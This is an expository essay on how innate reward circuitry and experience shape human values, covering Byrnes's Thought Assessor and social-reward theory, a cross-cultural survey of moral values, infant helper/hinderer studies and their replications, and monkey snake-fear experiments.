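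The simulated infant in Ullman, Harari and Dorfman's 2012 model learns this way, starting with moving objects, then hands, then the direction of a person's gaze. Marblestone adds that gaze can then be a teaching signal too. A child who can tell where a caretaker is looking can attend to the same thing, which helps the child imitate people and work out what they have in mind. The 2012 model covers only the steps up to gaze.

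Theories of the fear of spiders have changed in a similar way. Some evolutionary psychologists used to think that the fear was built in. According to a later account, people have only a built-in tendency to pay attention to shapes that look like spiders and snakes, which makes them more likely to learn to fear these animals. If that is right, an evolved prior helps produce the aversion, without a separate drive for spiders.

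Filial imprinting, in which a newly hatched chick learns whom to follow, is a clear natural example of a simple signal producing a complex value. An innate circuit responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby, which in normal conditions is nearly always a parent. While that circuit keeps the chick close, another part of the brain learns the object's details. Afterwards the chick follows only that individual, or something very like it. The mistakes chicks make fit this explanation well, since they can imprint on a human, or even on a glider, if that is what moves around near them at the right age. The innate circuit does not specify a parent, but chicks raised normally still end up following one.

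One of Turner's critics calls imprinting "proxy matching" and takes it as proof that evolution solved the problem of pointing to learned concepts. Turner's side replies that a chick can see its parent, so it never faced the hard form of the problem. The reply seems right, though imprinting is still good evidence that a crude signal can select a complicated learned target if the early environment is normal. It is weak evidence about targets such as death or fairness, which have no particular look or sound.

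Birdsong comes closer, because a young songbird learns what its song should sound like as well as how to sing it, and its genes could not contain its tutor's song. Marblestone thinks it is too much for a fixed innate circuit to store the song, compare each note with it and also detect when to stop correcting. On Byrnes's theory, the bird first learns something like a scoring function for how well a sound matches the tutor's, and the scores then serve as the reward that trains its singing.

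If that is right, an animal can reward itself based on a comparison made entirely inside its brain, using a standard it learned. The responses of the songbird's dopamine neurons support this, but they don't show how the bird acquires the mechanism that makes the comparison. The comparison is also unusually easy, since a note either matches the standard or doesn't.

### A Thought Assessor learns to predict laughter

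Byrnes's Thought Assessors avoid Turner's obstacle, that a learned concept has no predictable place in the brain, by using signals that do have one, such as those for laughing or goosebumps in the steering subsystem. Genes can build a small learner in the learning subsystem (mainly in the striatum and nearby areas, Byrnes thinks), give it a wide range of inputs from the cortex, and have it predict one of these signals. The learner then comes to use whichever concepts help with the prediction. Byrnes expects the brain to have hundreds or thousands of these assessors. One predicts how good or bad a thought is overall, and others predict reactions such as crying or running from a predator.

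Laughter is one of Byrnes's best-developed examples. Many biologists think it evolved to signal play, letting young animals bat and chase each other without seeming to attack. Byrnes proposes that circuits in the hypothalamus produce laughter when there are signs of mild danger but no other reason to think the animal is in serious trouble, as when a parent tickles a child. Marblestone reports that researchers have found such circuits in tickled rats.

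Suppose a father pretends to be a monster in the kitchen, then tickles his small daughter. At first only the tickle makes her laugh, through the innate circuit. But her cortex is also representing the monster game and the kitchen, and both feed into the assessor for laughter. Each input has a weight, and the assessor's prediction is the sum of the weights of its active inputs. The learning rule is the same as in the example of the baby and the bell, with a learning rate of 0.5, except that each surprise now adjusts the weights of all active inputs. All weights start at 0, and laughter counts as 1.

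| Event | Laughter | Prediction | Surprise | Weight of "game" after | Weight of "kitchen" after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game in the kitchen | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Kitchen, no game | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Game in the bedroom | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Kitchen, no game | 0 | 0.25 | −0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 |
| Game in the bedroom | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.125 |

After one game, the kitchen gets as much credit as the father's antics. Ordinary visits to the kitchen then lower its weight, while games in other rooms raise the weight of the antics. With enough repetition, the weight of the antics would approach 1 and that of the kitchen 0. The numbers are invented, but Byrnes's theory requires the weights to change in these directions, so that useful inputs stay connected and useless ones fade.

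The assessor's output then goes back to the steering subsystem, completing the cycle. Once the weight of the game is high, the steering subsystem can treat the prediction as good enough to act on, and the girl starts laughing when her father raises his hands. Byrnes calls this defer-to-predictor mode and compares it to a self-fulfilling prophecy. The steering subsystem must overrule the prediction some of the time, or wrong predictions would never be corrected. As her concepts develop, the same assessor can respond to teasing, confusion or social awkwardness, and as an adult she laughs at jokes and when she is nervous. Marblestone suggests that the laughter in turn helps her brain label certain people and situations as funny, safe or friendly.

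An assessor can learn the wrong association because it gives credit to whatever the learner is thinking about. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes imagines someone daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider appears. Without some safeguard, the brain would learn to be alarmed by Taylor Swift. He proposes that the spider detector also forces attention onto the spider, which interrupts the daydream, and that the assessor learns only while attention is on what the eyes are seeing. Genes can therefore influence which concept an assessor learns to respond to, wherever in the cortex that concept is, by controlling attention and the rate of learning.

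### How one person's feelings reach another's reward signals

Byrnes uses the same parts to explain why people care about each other. In his theory, innate detectors for human faces, voices and touch all turn on a single signal in the steering subsystem, which he calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag (a conspecific is a member of the same species). A Thought Assessor learns to predict this flag, so thinking about an absent friend can turn it on as well.

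Suppose you notice that your boss, Zoe, looks stressed. Byrnes proposes that the flag stops you attending to your own bodily sensations for a fraction of a second. Your concepts of feelings can then settle on whatever fits the rest of your thoughts, which are about Zoe. An assessor that learned to recognise stress from your own stress now responds to hers, and because the flag is on, the steering subsystem can treat its output as information about another person. A separate assessor, which learned from what you see, predicts how a meeting with Zoe will make you feel.

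This would give innate circuits access to another person's feelings but to nothing else in that person's mind. If Zoe is looking at a saxophone, the brainstem can't use that fact because it has no representation of saxophones, but it does have signals for arousal, pain and pleasure. Byrnes infers that social drives respond directly only to what other people seem to feel, and he thinks everyday experience supports this.

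*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, a post its author labels "pretty speculative", proposes that empathy needs no special machinery because it follows from the way brains learn to predict reward. On this view, another person's pain resembles your own, so a predictor of your own pain will respond to both. Byrnes's objection to ideas of this kind is that further learning would remove the response. If seeing a friend's burnt hand produced 0.6 of your reaction to being burnt, and your learning rate were 0.5, the reaction would drop to 0.3 the next time and then to 0.15, as you learned that your friend's burns don't hurt you.

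In Byrnes's version, the reaction lasts because the assessor learns only while you are attending to your own body, and the flag has just turned your attention away from it. This is a neat solution, but it relies on lapses of attention so short that, as Byrnes says, people can hardly notice them.

The steering subsystem now has a signal that someone seems pleased or displeased. To get from there to a reward, Byrnes adds a setting for whether that person is a friend or an enemy, and a measure of how much the encounter matters, which he takes from the burst of arousal on noticing the person. Roughly:

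reward = friend or enemy × importance × how pleased the other person seems

Suppose a colleague's apparent mood is −0.5 (unhappy) and the encounter's importance is 1. If the colleague is a friend (+1), you get a reward of −0.5 and feel bad. If the colleague is an enemy (−1), you get +0.5 and enjoy it. If the colleague is only an acquaintance and the importance is 0.2, you hardly care. Byrnes gives no figures, but he describes the reward changing sign for enemies and scaling with importance. He calls this the compassion / spite circuit.

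*Social drives 1* (2025) divides the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, depending on whether the other person is thinking about you.

| | They aren't thinking about you | They are thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward | Approval Reward |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward | Provocation Reward |

These names refer to clusters of situations in which the one circuit produces reward. They are not four separate drives.

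### What Sympathy Reward teaches

Sympathy Reward makes people want their friends and others they admire to be happy. Byrnes thinks it also contributes to moral principles. The idea that nobody should have to suffer strikes people as good, and he attributes much of that reaction to Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward. On this account, people have many small reactions to particular individuals and generalize them into a principle about everyone.

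The same reward can also make people callous. A friend's suffering is unpleasant to think about, and a learner will pick up anything that makes the unpleasantness stop. Helping the friend works, but so does looking away, or deciding that the sufferer is an enemy, is unimportant, or is really doing fine. People can also stop seeing someone as a person, for instance by concentrating on a deformity instead of the face, and then the flag never turns on. Byrnes asks why people don't always avoid the unpleasantness in these ways. Part of his answer is that they like to think of themselves as compassionate because others would admire it, a motive he attributes to Approval Reward.

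Errors also occur in the other direction, such as concern for the welfare of teddy bears. Because Sympathy Reward responds to how people feel, it gives some motive to slip an antidepressant into an unhappy person's drink against their wishes. Most people are horrified by the idea, which Byrnes again attributes to Approval Reward, since it usually outweighs Sympathy Reward when the two conflict.

### What Approval Reward teaches

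In Byrnes's theory, Approval Reward needs no extra circuit. The flag turns on most strongly when someone turns to face you, makes eye contact or says hello. At those moments that person is nearly always thinking about you, so any pleasure or displeasure they feel is largely with you. After enough encounters like this, you want them to like you and what you do.

A child who wanted only praise would behave well only when someone was watching. Byrnes uses another spider example to explain how having principles differs from wanting praise. If the brain's reward function responded only to the sight of a spider, a frightened person would soon learn to feel better by shutting their eyes. But Thought Assessors feed into the steering subsystem, so merely believing that a spider is nearby produces a negative reward, and the fear lasts. He argues that imagining a friend's contempt is unpleasant in the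 same way, even when the friend will never find out what the person did.

In *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, Byrnes says that Approval Reward probably fires thousands of times a day. He credits it with many values and habits, including seeking status, avoiding blame, following the norms of one's group, taking pride in doing so when alone, and shunning people who don't. He also credits it with people's opinions about their own wants, such as wishing they wanted sweets less or enjoyed homework more. Byrnes thinks the wants people endorse are mostly the ones that would impress their friends and idols.

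Byrnes extends this to long-term plans. An 18-year-old who takes a chemistry class in order to become a doctor has never been a doctor, so past experience of the job can't make the class attractive. In Byrnes's view, the student is drawn by the pride of being on the way to becoming one, which they feel immediately. Likewise, a person saving for a car enjoys telling friends about it, or imagining doing so. Pride surely does keep many people going, as these examples suggest, but they are less persuasive about where it comes from. Parents and teachers also praise patience and hard work, and a person might acquire the habit of taking pride in such plans in several ways.

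One reader of Byrnes's work pointed out that Approval Reward explains why you would be honest if people approve of honesty, but doesn't obviously explain why you would punish a liar. If nobody had ever punished anyone for lying, you would have no reason to expect approval for being the first, and the practice could never start. Byrnes answered that people already get angry at those who make their lives worse, such as a sister who always argues for sushi when you want pizza. Everyone therefore learns that anger at someone is a sign of what the angry person dislikes. Getting angry at a liar then becomes a way to show an admired friend that you care about honesty. Byrnes admitted that he hadn't worked out how a person comes to count as an enemy.

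The philosophy paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have worked as reward and punishment since early in human history, and that norms spread through groups in this way. This account assumes that people find approval rewarding, but it doesn't depend on Byrnes's circuit and would still hold if he were wrong about the hypothalamus.

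In Byrnes's account, people with the same circuit can still differ, because much depends on their arousal systems and experience. Some people react little to a voice across the room but strongly to eye contact, so they get most of their social reward when others are thinking about them, and end up caring a lot about being liked. Others react strongly to people at a distance and find eye contact overwhelming. Byrnes suggests that this is why many autistic people have a weak drive for approval but fairly typical compassion, though this is a guess.

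### How much of this anyone has tested

Byrnes reports less confidence in the later parts of his theory. He considers the innate detectors and the short-term predictors (his more technical name for the Thought Assessors) "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about the role of attention and the brief reading of other people's feelings. He describes the compassion / spite circuit as speculative, and oversimplified at best.

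Byrnes is more confident than the published evidence would justify for most readers. Work on animals supports the innate detectors, though he isn't sure that the visual ones are all in the superior colliculus, and he has criticised the methods of some studies. The findings on imprinting and on dopamine signals in songbirds show that learning of this general kind occurs, but not that Thought Assessors are the mechanism. Marblestone says that the theory's account of where the assessors are in the brain isn't fully worked out.

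There is even less evidence for the social rewards. As far as Byrnes knows, nobody has found the neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy. He cites experiments in which rats helped other rats. In a study by Márquez and colleagues (2015), they did so by choosing one arm of a T-shaped maze. In a study by Bartal and colleagues (2014), rats freed others from restraints, but only when they felt friendly towards them. The second result fits a friend-or-enemy setting, but Byrnes points out that his circuit isn't needed to explain either result, since a rat might find another rat's happy squeak rewarding.

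The theory has also changed quickly, which is a reason not to rely much on the current version. Byrnes used to think that a person's approval is rewarding to the extent that you admire them, and now thinks that it depends on how much is at stake in dealing with them. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier post, *[Valence series] 4. Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

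Parts of the theory are testable. Byrnes suggests finding the brainstem's face detector, tracing which cells it sends signals to, and studying those cells one group at a time for anything that behaves like the flag. A stronger test would be to turn off such a group in young animals and see whether the animals still come to care about their companions. Marblestone thinks testing the theory properly would take large brain-mapping projects and new research groups, and probably more than a few years.

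### Could a few general drives be enough?

One critic argued in an exchange with Byrnes that much less needs to be innate, because the main human drives are curiosity and empowerment, meaning a drive to gain and keep the ability to affect what happens. Knowledge and options make almost any goal easier to reach, so a learner with these drives would come to want many of the same things as other people without a separate drive for each. People would not need an innate fear of death, for example, because death removes every option. The same drives would explain children's play, how quickly people learn the value of money, and the pursuit of status. The critic had some evidence from people playing Atari games and Minecraft, where simple measures of curiosity fit human behaviour somewhat better than empowerment did.

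Byrnes accepts that people mostly learn to avoid death for the sake of other goals, but he doesn't think the same is true of revenge. People usually take revenge because they feel a burning desire for it, not because they have worked out that a reputation for it is useful. They sometimes ruin their own lives to get it, which is hard to explain as a way of keeping options open. He also points out that a learner could be curious about endless things, such as the shapes of pebbles, so people must have something that directs their curiosity towards other people and their speech.

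Both the critic and Byrnes take intermediate positions. The critic accepted that anger is innate and that altruism and empathy depend partly on built-in circuitry, and thought that guilt, generosity and the sense of justice develop from these through learning. Byrnes leaned against the idea that one innate circuit underlies several social emotions, but was open to it. His later theory derives compassion, spite and the desire for approval from a single circuit, which brings him closer to the critic on the number of drives. They still disagree about status, which the critic derives from empowerment, whereas Byrnes thinks that people want to be liked for its own sake and often seek power in order to be liked.

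Byrnes notes that social drives vary enormously between neurotypical people, autistic people and sociopaths, while people in all three groups can be clever and good at getting difficult things done. If curiosity and empowerment were enough to produce concern for others, a clever and ambitious sociopath should have acquired it. This is some evidence against the strongest version of the general-drives view, which the critic didn't defend. It doesn't show how large the additional innate part has to be, and a small circuit for empathy might work as well as the more elaborate one that Byrnes describes.

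## Do people everywhere come to value the same things?

If everyone's learning starts from the same innate reward circuitry, people who grow up in very different places should still come to value many of the same things. Philosophers argued about whether they do long before anyone had good data. John Locke wrote in 1690 that almost every rule of virtue was condemned by some society. David Hume wrote in 1751 that people in all nations and ages admired justice, courage, friendship and fidelity. In 2007 the philosopher Jesse Prinz took a view closer to Locke's, writing that it is difficult to find examples of moral universals.

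In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used ethnographies, the accounts anthropologists write after living with a people, to examine whether people everywhere value the same things. According to their theory, morality-as-cooperation, morals are solutions to the problems that come up whenever people live together, such as how to share food or whom to trust. Some of these solutions may be instincts and others inventions. Curry and colleagues took seven such problems from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, and predicted that people everywhere would approve of the behaviour that solves each one.

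### Sixty societies and seven values

The evidence came from the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies with a standard sample of 60 societies from six parts of the world. The sample includes the Mbuti and the Copper Inuit as well as Korea and the Scottish Highlands. For each society, the archive has at least 1,200 pages of reliable material, and at least one trained ethnographer with a working knowledge of the language lived there for more than a year.

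Curry and Mullins read 3,460 paragraphs about right and wrong, from 603 works dating from 1704 to 2009, and noted which ones presented one of the seven behaviours as good or bad. A third reader, who did not know the hypothesis, then coded the 1,426 paragraphs that looked relevant, and the three resolved all their disagreements by discussion. The behaviour was considered good in 961 of the 962 resulting judgements.

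| Behaviour | An example from the coding rules | Societies with evidence, out of 60 | Favourable paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respecting property | Not stealing, "from your group at least" | 54 | 218 |
| Helping family | Caring for a frail relative | 47 | 214 |
| Helping one's group | Siding with the group in a dispute | 44 | 127 |
| Reciprocating | Returning a favour, or seeking revenge | 43 | 151 |
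| Respecting superiors | Obeying those higher in a hierarchy | 35 | 133 |
| Being brave | Withstanding pain | 32 | 101 |
| Dividing a disputed resource | Meeting in the middle over a border | 9 | 17 |

The one unfavourable paragraph concerned the Chuuk, who live on Pacific islands. An ethnographer reported that they admired people who stole openly, because it showed the thief was not intimidated by anyone. Seven other paragraphs about the Chuuk describe respect for property as good.

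Part of this near-perfect score comes from how Curry and colleagues set up the question. A paragraph that merely mentioned "family loyalty" counted as approval. The rule for property covers theft within the group, so a people who forbade stealing at home and praised raids on their neighbours would still count in favour. The theory also accounts for exceptions by allowing people to condemn one form of cooperation when it gets in the way of a larger one, as when thieves loyally help each other rob a bank. Paul Bloom, a psychologist at Yale who commented on the paper, said he was uncertain what would show the theory to be false. But Locke claimed that nearly every virtue is condemned by some whole society, and if he were right, a search of 60 societies ought to have turned up more than one paragraph in his favour.

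The result is more certain for some of the seven than for others. Suppose one society in twenty condemned respect for property. If the 54 societies with evidence were a random and independent sample, the chance of finding no such society among them would be 0.95⁵⁴, or about 6 percent. Only nine societies had evidence on dividing disputed resources, so the corresponding chance would be 0.95⁹, or about 63 percent. The readers also agreed least about this category at first, because the third reader counted all praise of sharing and the other two counted only sharing that settled a dispute. They never disagreed about whether a paragraph was favourable or unfavourable, so the uncertainty is about how common this value is.

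Curry and colleagues found about four of the seven values in the average society, but they tended to find more where the archive had more paragraphs (a correlation of 0.43). Many of the gaps in the table probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down, so a gap does not mean that a society lacks the value.

### Finer questions, less agreement

Other researchers had already asked narrower questions and got more varied answers, several of which Curry and colleagues collected. In one standard set of cultures, loyalty to the local community was moderate or stronger in 77 of 83, loyalty to the wider society reached that level in 60 of 84, and loyalty within ethnic groups was at least middling in 45 of 86. The scales differ a little, but nearly all societies seem to value loyalty to the people nearby, while they differ over how far it should extend.

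Revenge shows the same thing. The coding rules treat it as a form of reciprocity, one of the seven values, but only 48 of the 80 cultures with data prescribed it. In a larger set of 168 societies, 90 considered vengeance by a kin group legitimate and 38 made it a moral duty. Someone raised in one of those 38 would feel obliged to do what people in many other places consider merely allowed, or wrong.

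Questionnaires also suggest agreement on the broad headings. Students in 20 countries answered the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's survey of basic values, and their answers suggest that people widely approve of helping their group and respecting superiors. However, students have a lot in common wherever they live, and Curry and colleagues object that such questionnaires typically ask whether a person or society has a trait, when they should ask whether the trait is good. Curry and colleagues also cite economic games, in which players decide how to split real resources. Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran such games in small-scale societies, and Curry and colleagues conclude from the results that equal shares are a common choice across cultures, although offers also differed a good deal between groups.

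### The same list in a different order

The ethnographic survey could record whether a society approved of something but not how strongly, which may matter more for how people live. From their reading, Curry and colleagues had the impression that societies rank the same values differently. Some put family before the group, and others did the reverse. Some people felt an overwhelming duty to take revenge, while others gave it up to keep the peace within the group. The researchers also came across 18 cases in which two of the seven values conflicted, half of them between family and group.

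Such disagreements can arise within a single tradition. David Wong, a philosopher who commented on the survey, gives the case of a son whose father steals a sheep. Confucius said the son should not report his father. Xunzi, a later Confucian, said a son should do what is right rather than obey his father when the two conflict. Both men thought that sons owed their fathers a great deal and that stealing was wrong. Wong doubts that there is always a single correct way to settle such conflicts, and he expects societies to differ in how they weigh personal autonomy against duties to family and group.

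There is some agreement across cultures about how values rank. In an earlier survey that Curry and colleagues summarise, people in India, Indonesia, Iran, Italy, the United States and Yugoslavia rated various offences. They generally agreed on how far to tolerate each one, how much punishment it deserved, and even how the offences ranked against each other. But people may agree more easily when ranking crimes than when deciding whether to betray a brother or a village.

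People also differ over whom a value covers. Curry and colleagues found that almost every society approved of property rights, but societies varied considerably in who could own what, and some let people own other people. Two societies can agree that theft is wrong while one of them counts slaves as property. Reporting only that both respect property would omit the difference that matters most to the slaves.

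Even two people in the same room can agree on a value and disagree about what it requires. In another comment on the survey, Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as the other before they shared the earnings. Each thought the fairer split was the one that paid them more, which was three-to-one for the player who had done more work and equal for the player who had done less.

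The seven leave out some values. Bloom points out that people everywhere care about sex and about the treatment of the dead, and he finds it implausible that someone who is outraged by bestiality is objecting to a lack of cooperation. Smith and Kurzban mention the ban on killing or eating cows in India. Curry and colleagues replied that many rules about sex may turn out to be about cooperation, and they accepted that their theory may not explain all of morality. The examples of cows and the dead show that people in every society care deeply about the same subjects but don't necessarily reach the same verdicts on them.

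The evidence suggests that people everywhere agree a good deal on short statements such as "help your family" and "don't steal from your own group". They agree much less on which duty takes priority when two conflict, and very little on who counts as a member of the group or as an owner. Even if everyone had identical innate reward circuitry, their answers to these questions could still come entirely from experience.

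A society's norms can also differ from what its members value. When an ethnographer reports that a people respect their elders, some of those people may be following the norm grudgingly. Bloom has utilitarian friends who think kinship carries no special moral weight, and he notes that some anarchist communities reject deference to superiors. Curry and colleagues answered that such views are outliers. They may be right, but the survey didn't count individuals, so it can't show how common these views are.

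### Why agreement doesn't show that a value is built in

Even if every society approved of the same seven things, at least two explanations for this agreement would not require an innate preference for any of them.

One is that everyone has the same problems. This is Curry's own account of the results in Quartz's *the seven moral rules that supposedly unite humanity*, where he says that people everywhere face a similar set of social problems and solve them with a similar set of rules. A simple game shows how a rule about property could come about in this way. Two people both want a piece of food worth 4. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning it, and the loser suffers an injury that costs 10. On average each can expect

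(4 − 10) / 2 = −3

If both instead follow the rule that whoever had the food first keeps it, each is first about half the time, nobody gets hurt, and on average each can expect

(4 + 0) / 2 = 2

If everyone else follows the rule, a person who always fights also does worse than they do. When the fighter has the food first, the other person leaves it alone and the fighter keeps the 4. When the other person has it first, they defend it and the fighter can expect −3. The fighter's average is (4 − 3) / 2 = 0.5, which is less than the average of 2 for following the rule.

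The people in this game don't need an innate respect for property, as long as they want food, dislike injury, and can learn from experience or from each other. Two groups that never met could both settle on the rule and condemn theft. Real people may well have some inborn feeling about possession too, since many other animals defer to whoever has something first. But the agreement between societies would look much the same with or without that feeling.

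The other explanation is that societies copy from their neighbours and inherit from their ancestors. Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. If ten villages descend from one and share a rule, they are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. The survey's 60 societies come from a sample designed to reduce this problem, though Curry and colleagues acknowledge that some of it remains. The percentages above assume independent societies, so they make the survey's evidence look somewhat stronger than it is.

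In their reply to the comments, Curry and colleagues present the claim that moral thinking rests partly on innate machinery as an extra hypothesis that can be added to the theory and tested. For instance, researchers could use evidence from twins to check whether each kind of moral concern is heritable.

Herbert Gintis, an economist who welcomed the survey, thought the innate part was a moral sense rather than particular rules. In his view, the rules of other animals' societies are in their genes, while humans make up their own and keep changing them. To live by rules, people need a moral sense that makes them enjoy following them, feel ashamed of breaking them and take offence when others do. This is close to Byrnes's Approval Reward. The same motive in everyone could lead one society to treat revenge as a duty and another to abhor it. Differences between societies are therefore no better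 evidence against shared circuitry than similarities are for it.

### What babies prefer

Studying very young babies avoids some of these difficulties, because they haven't had time to learn their society's values. Their earliest reactions, such as liking sugar and being drawn to faces and speech, are reasonable evidence of shared innate drives and evolved priors, but these reactions only involve tastes and attention.

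The best-known evidence of something closer to a moral preference comes from *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), by Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom. Babies aged 6 and 10 months watched a puppet called the Climber try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes the Helper bumped it up the hill from below, and in others the Hinderer bumped it back down. Once the babies were used to these scenes, the experimenters put the Helper and the Hinderer within reach. According to HealthDay's *Babies Identify and Prefer Helpful People*, all of the 6-month-olds reached for the Helper, and so did 14 of the 10-month-olds. The experimenters then swapped the characters and the direction of movement in a second version, to check that the babies were not simply choosing a look they liked.

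Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom thought the choice had something in common with a moral judgement. In a passage that Goldman quotes in *origins of morality puppet show style*, they pointed out that the babies had no history with either character and nothing to gain, and were judging how one stranger treated another. They also said their findings supported the view that this ability is universal and unlearned. The experiment could not establish these claims on its own. By six months, a baby knows people who pick it up, feed it and fetch things it can't reach, and has had plenty of opportunity to learn that helpers are good to have around.

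Other psychologists doubted that the babies were responding to helping. The Climber bounced in some of the scenes, and babies like things that bounce. *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?* argues that the babies reached for whichever character they had seen alongside the bouncing, and reports that changing such details easily shifted their preference in the hill scene. It argues that the same explanation could cover two other set-ups in which Hamlin and Wynn had found that babies preferred helpers, and even a result in which 8-month-olds preferred a character who hindered a badly behaved one.

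In *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, Hamlin (2015) replied with new experiments that tested the bouncing against a social cue, the direction of the Climber's gaze. A Climber that looks towards the top of the hill seems to want to get there, and Hamlin reported that this gaze produced the preference for the Helper. If that is right, babies need to see that the Climber has a goal before they recognise the Helper as helping, which would support the original interpretation.

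A later study made it less clear that babies prefer the Helper. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) repeated the experiment with older babies, 14 to 16 months old, using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin about the procedure. Of the 32 babies, 16 reached for the Helper, the number expected by chance.

A sample of 32 can rule out a strong preference but not a weak one. If three quarters of babies preferred the Helper, 16 or fewer of the 32 would choose it about once in 500 attempts. If the true figure were 60 percent, this would happen about once in six. Schlingloff and colleagues suggested that the effect might be smaller than first estimated, or that their videos and procedure did not produce it reliably.

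Telling a weak preference from no preference takes far more babies than one laboratory can usually recruit. ManyBabies, a network of infant researchers who run the same study in many laboratories, therefore repeated the hill experiment. *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* concludes that the results are evidence against a preference for helpers in this set-up, and that the effect is weaker than researchers had estimated, develops later, or does not exist.

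A preference that appears later would not support the claim that it is unlearned, because babies would have had more time to learn it. A later start also fits poorly with the results of Schlingloff and colleagues, whose babies were older than those in the original study but split evenly, though they watched videos instead of live puppets. The ManyBabies result applies to the hill scene, and babies might still show a preference in some of the other set-ups. But the hill scene was the foundation for the others, and after a failure on this scale it would be unwise to base an argument about innate morality on any of them until other laboratories have repeated them.

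The loss matters more for people who think babies are born with moral judgement than it does for Byrnes. In his theory, children learn to care about others over many encounters. A six-month-old might have made some progress or hardly any, so he would have no reason to expect a baby that age to judge between two strangers. For the same reason, the hill experiment doesn't support his theory.

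## Do shared values come from shared circuits or from shared upbringing?

A value that people everywhere share could come from their innate reward circuitry or from experiences that nearly every child has, such as depending on adults and getting cheated. Asking people in more societies won't show which. Cases where biology and experience don't vary together are more useful. In some, experimenters controlled nearly everything an animal ever saw, and in others, doctors and parents gave a child an upbringing that didn't match the child's biology. Comparing identical and fraternal twins also helps, because identical twins share more of their genes but both kinds grow up in the same sort of home.

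### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

Many people have phobias of snakes, spiders or heights, but few have phobias of hammers or electrical outlets, which are at least as likely to hurt them today. In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman explained the difference with preparedness theory, which holds that evolution disposed people to quickly learn to fear whatever endangered their ancestors. Such a disposition would be an evolved prior.

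Laboratory-born monkeys are better subjects for testing this than human adults, who have all already heard about snakes. Cook and Mineka had found that laboratory-reared monkeys with no fear of snakes usually acquire an intense one after watching another monkey panic at a snake. In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys* (1989), they asked whether monkeys would learn to fear flowers just as easily.

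Researchers filmed two monkeys reacting with terror to a live snake and a very large toy snake, then edited the tapes. In one version the monkey seemed terrified of a smaller toy snake, and in the other, of artificial flowers. Both versions used the same footage of the monkey, so the fear was identical.

Twenty-two laboratory-reared monkeys each watched one of the two versions in 12 sessions over three to four weeks. Before and after these sessions, the experimenters put a treat on a ledge behind an open box, so the monkey had to reach over whatever was in the box to get it. They timed the reach, up to 60 seconds, and counted signs of distress such as grimacing, clutching the cage and backing away. At first both groups reached over everything quickly. Afterwards, the monkeys that had watched the snake version were slower and more distressed with a toy snake in the box than with a wooden block.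 The monkeys that had watched the flower version reached over flowers as readily as before.

In a second experiment, with 20 monkeys, Cook and Mineka used a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Every monkey saw both toys and the same amount of terror, but the toy paired with the terror differed. Monkeys that saw the model monkey panic at the crocodile became afraid of it. Those that saw it panic at the rabbit became afraid of neither toy, so a general state of alarm wasn't enough to make the crocodile frightening. Monkeys can also learn about flowers. In an earlier experiment, they learned about flowers on video roughly as fast as about toy snakes when either one signalled a reward.

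The experiments used only 42 monkeys, and a failure to learn in 12 sessions doesn't show that no monkey could ever learn to fear a flower. The final test came two to five days after the last video, though in earlier experiments the fear of snakes had lasted three months. Some results from a second testing apparatus fell just short of statistical significance. It's also unclear which feature the monkeys responded to, though it can't have been movement or smell, since the toy snakes had neither. And there is little direct evidence that crocodiles ever preyed on the ancestors of rhesus monkeys, so the evolutionary explanation is firmer for snakes.

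Still, the experiment separates biology from experience unusually cleanly. The same lesson taught the monkeys to fear toy snakes but not another object, so they brought some bias to it. But they weren't afraid of toy snakes until they saw the videos. Two troops with the same circuits could easily differ in whether they feared snakes, depending on whether any member had shown that fear in front of the others.

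### Do people have the same bias?

The evidence from people is weaker. In the standard experiment, a researcher shows someone pictures of snakes or spiders and other pictures, such as flowers, all paired with electric shocks. The researcher then stops the shocks and measures how long each picture keeps making the person sweat slightly. Preparedness theory predicts that the response to snakes will last longer.

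Åhs and colleagues reviewed these experiments in 2018, found that fewer than a third supported the prediction, and concluded that the theory doesn't explain where phobias come from. In *Åhs et al.'s (2018) Systematic review on biological preparedness*, the psychologist Marco Del Giudice objected to the way they counted, because most small studies will miss an effect that is real but small. He estimated that a typical study, with 54 participants, would have detected an effect of the likely size between 27 and 54 percent of the time, depending on how strongly each person's responses to different pictures were correlated. By his own count, 11 of 26 tests, or 42 percent, had found the effect, about what one would expect if it exists.

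The bias would have to be small, though. Del Giudice's estimate falls to about 1 percent of the variation in the response when he excludes the studies by Arne Öhman's group, which first reported the bias. He suspects that selective reporting inflated the early results and thinks the bias may be too weak to explain phobias.

Another problem is that fear of guns can follow the same pattern as fear of snakes in these experiments. In a 2019 comparison, researchers used shocks to train people to fear both, then told them the shocks would stop. Fear of both dropped, with no difference between them. Evolution can't have prepared anyone to fear guns, so what people learn from their culture about danger may be enough to produce the pattern.

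*Understanding animal fears*, a study of how people rate different animals, offers a rival explanation. Ratings of how unpredictable an animal seems account for 98 percent of the differences in how much people fear each animal, and ratings of how uncontrollable it seems account for 94 percent. But these figures are based on average ratings for each animal, which nearly always correlate more strongly than individual answers do. People may also call an animal unpredictable because they already fear it. And the rival explanation doesn't easily account for Cook and Mineka's monkeys, which learned to fear motionless toys that they'd had no chance to find unpredictable.

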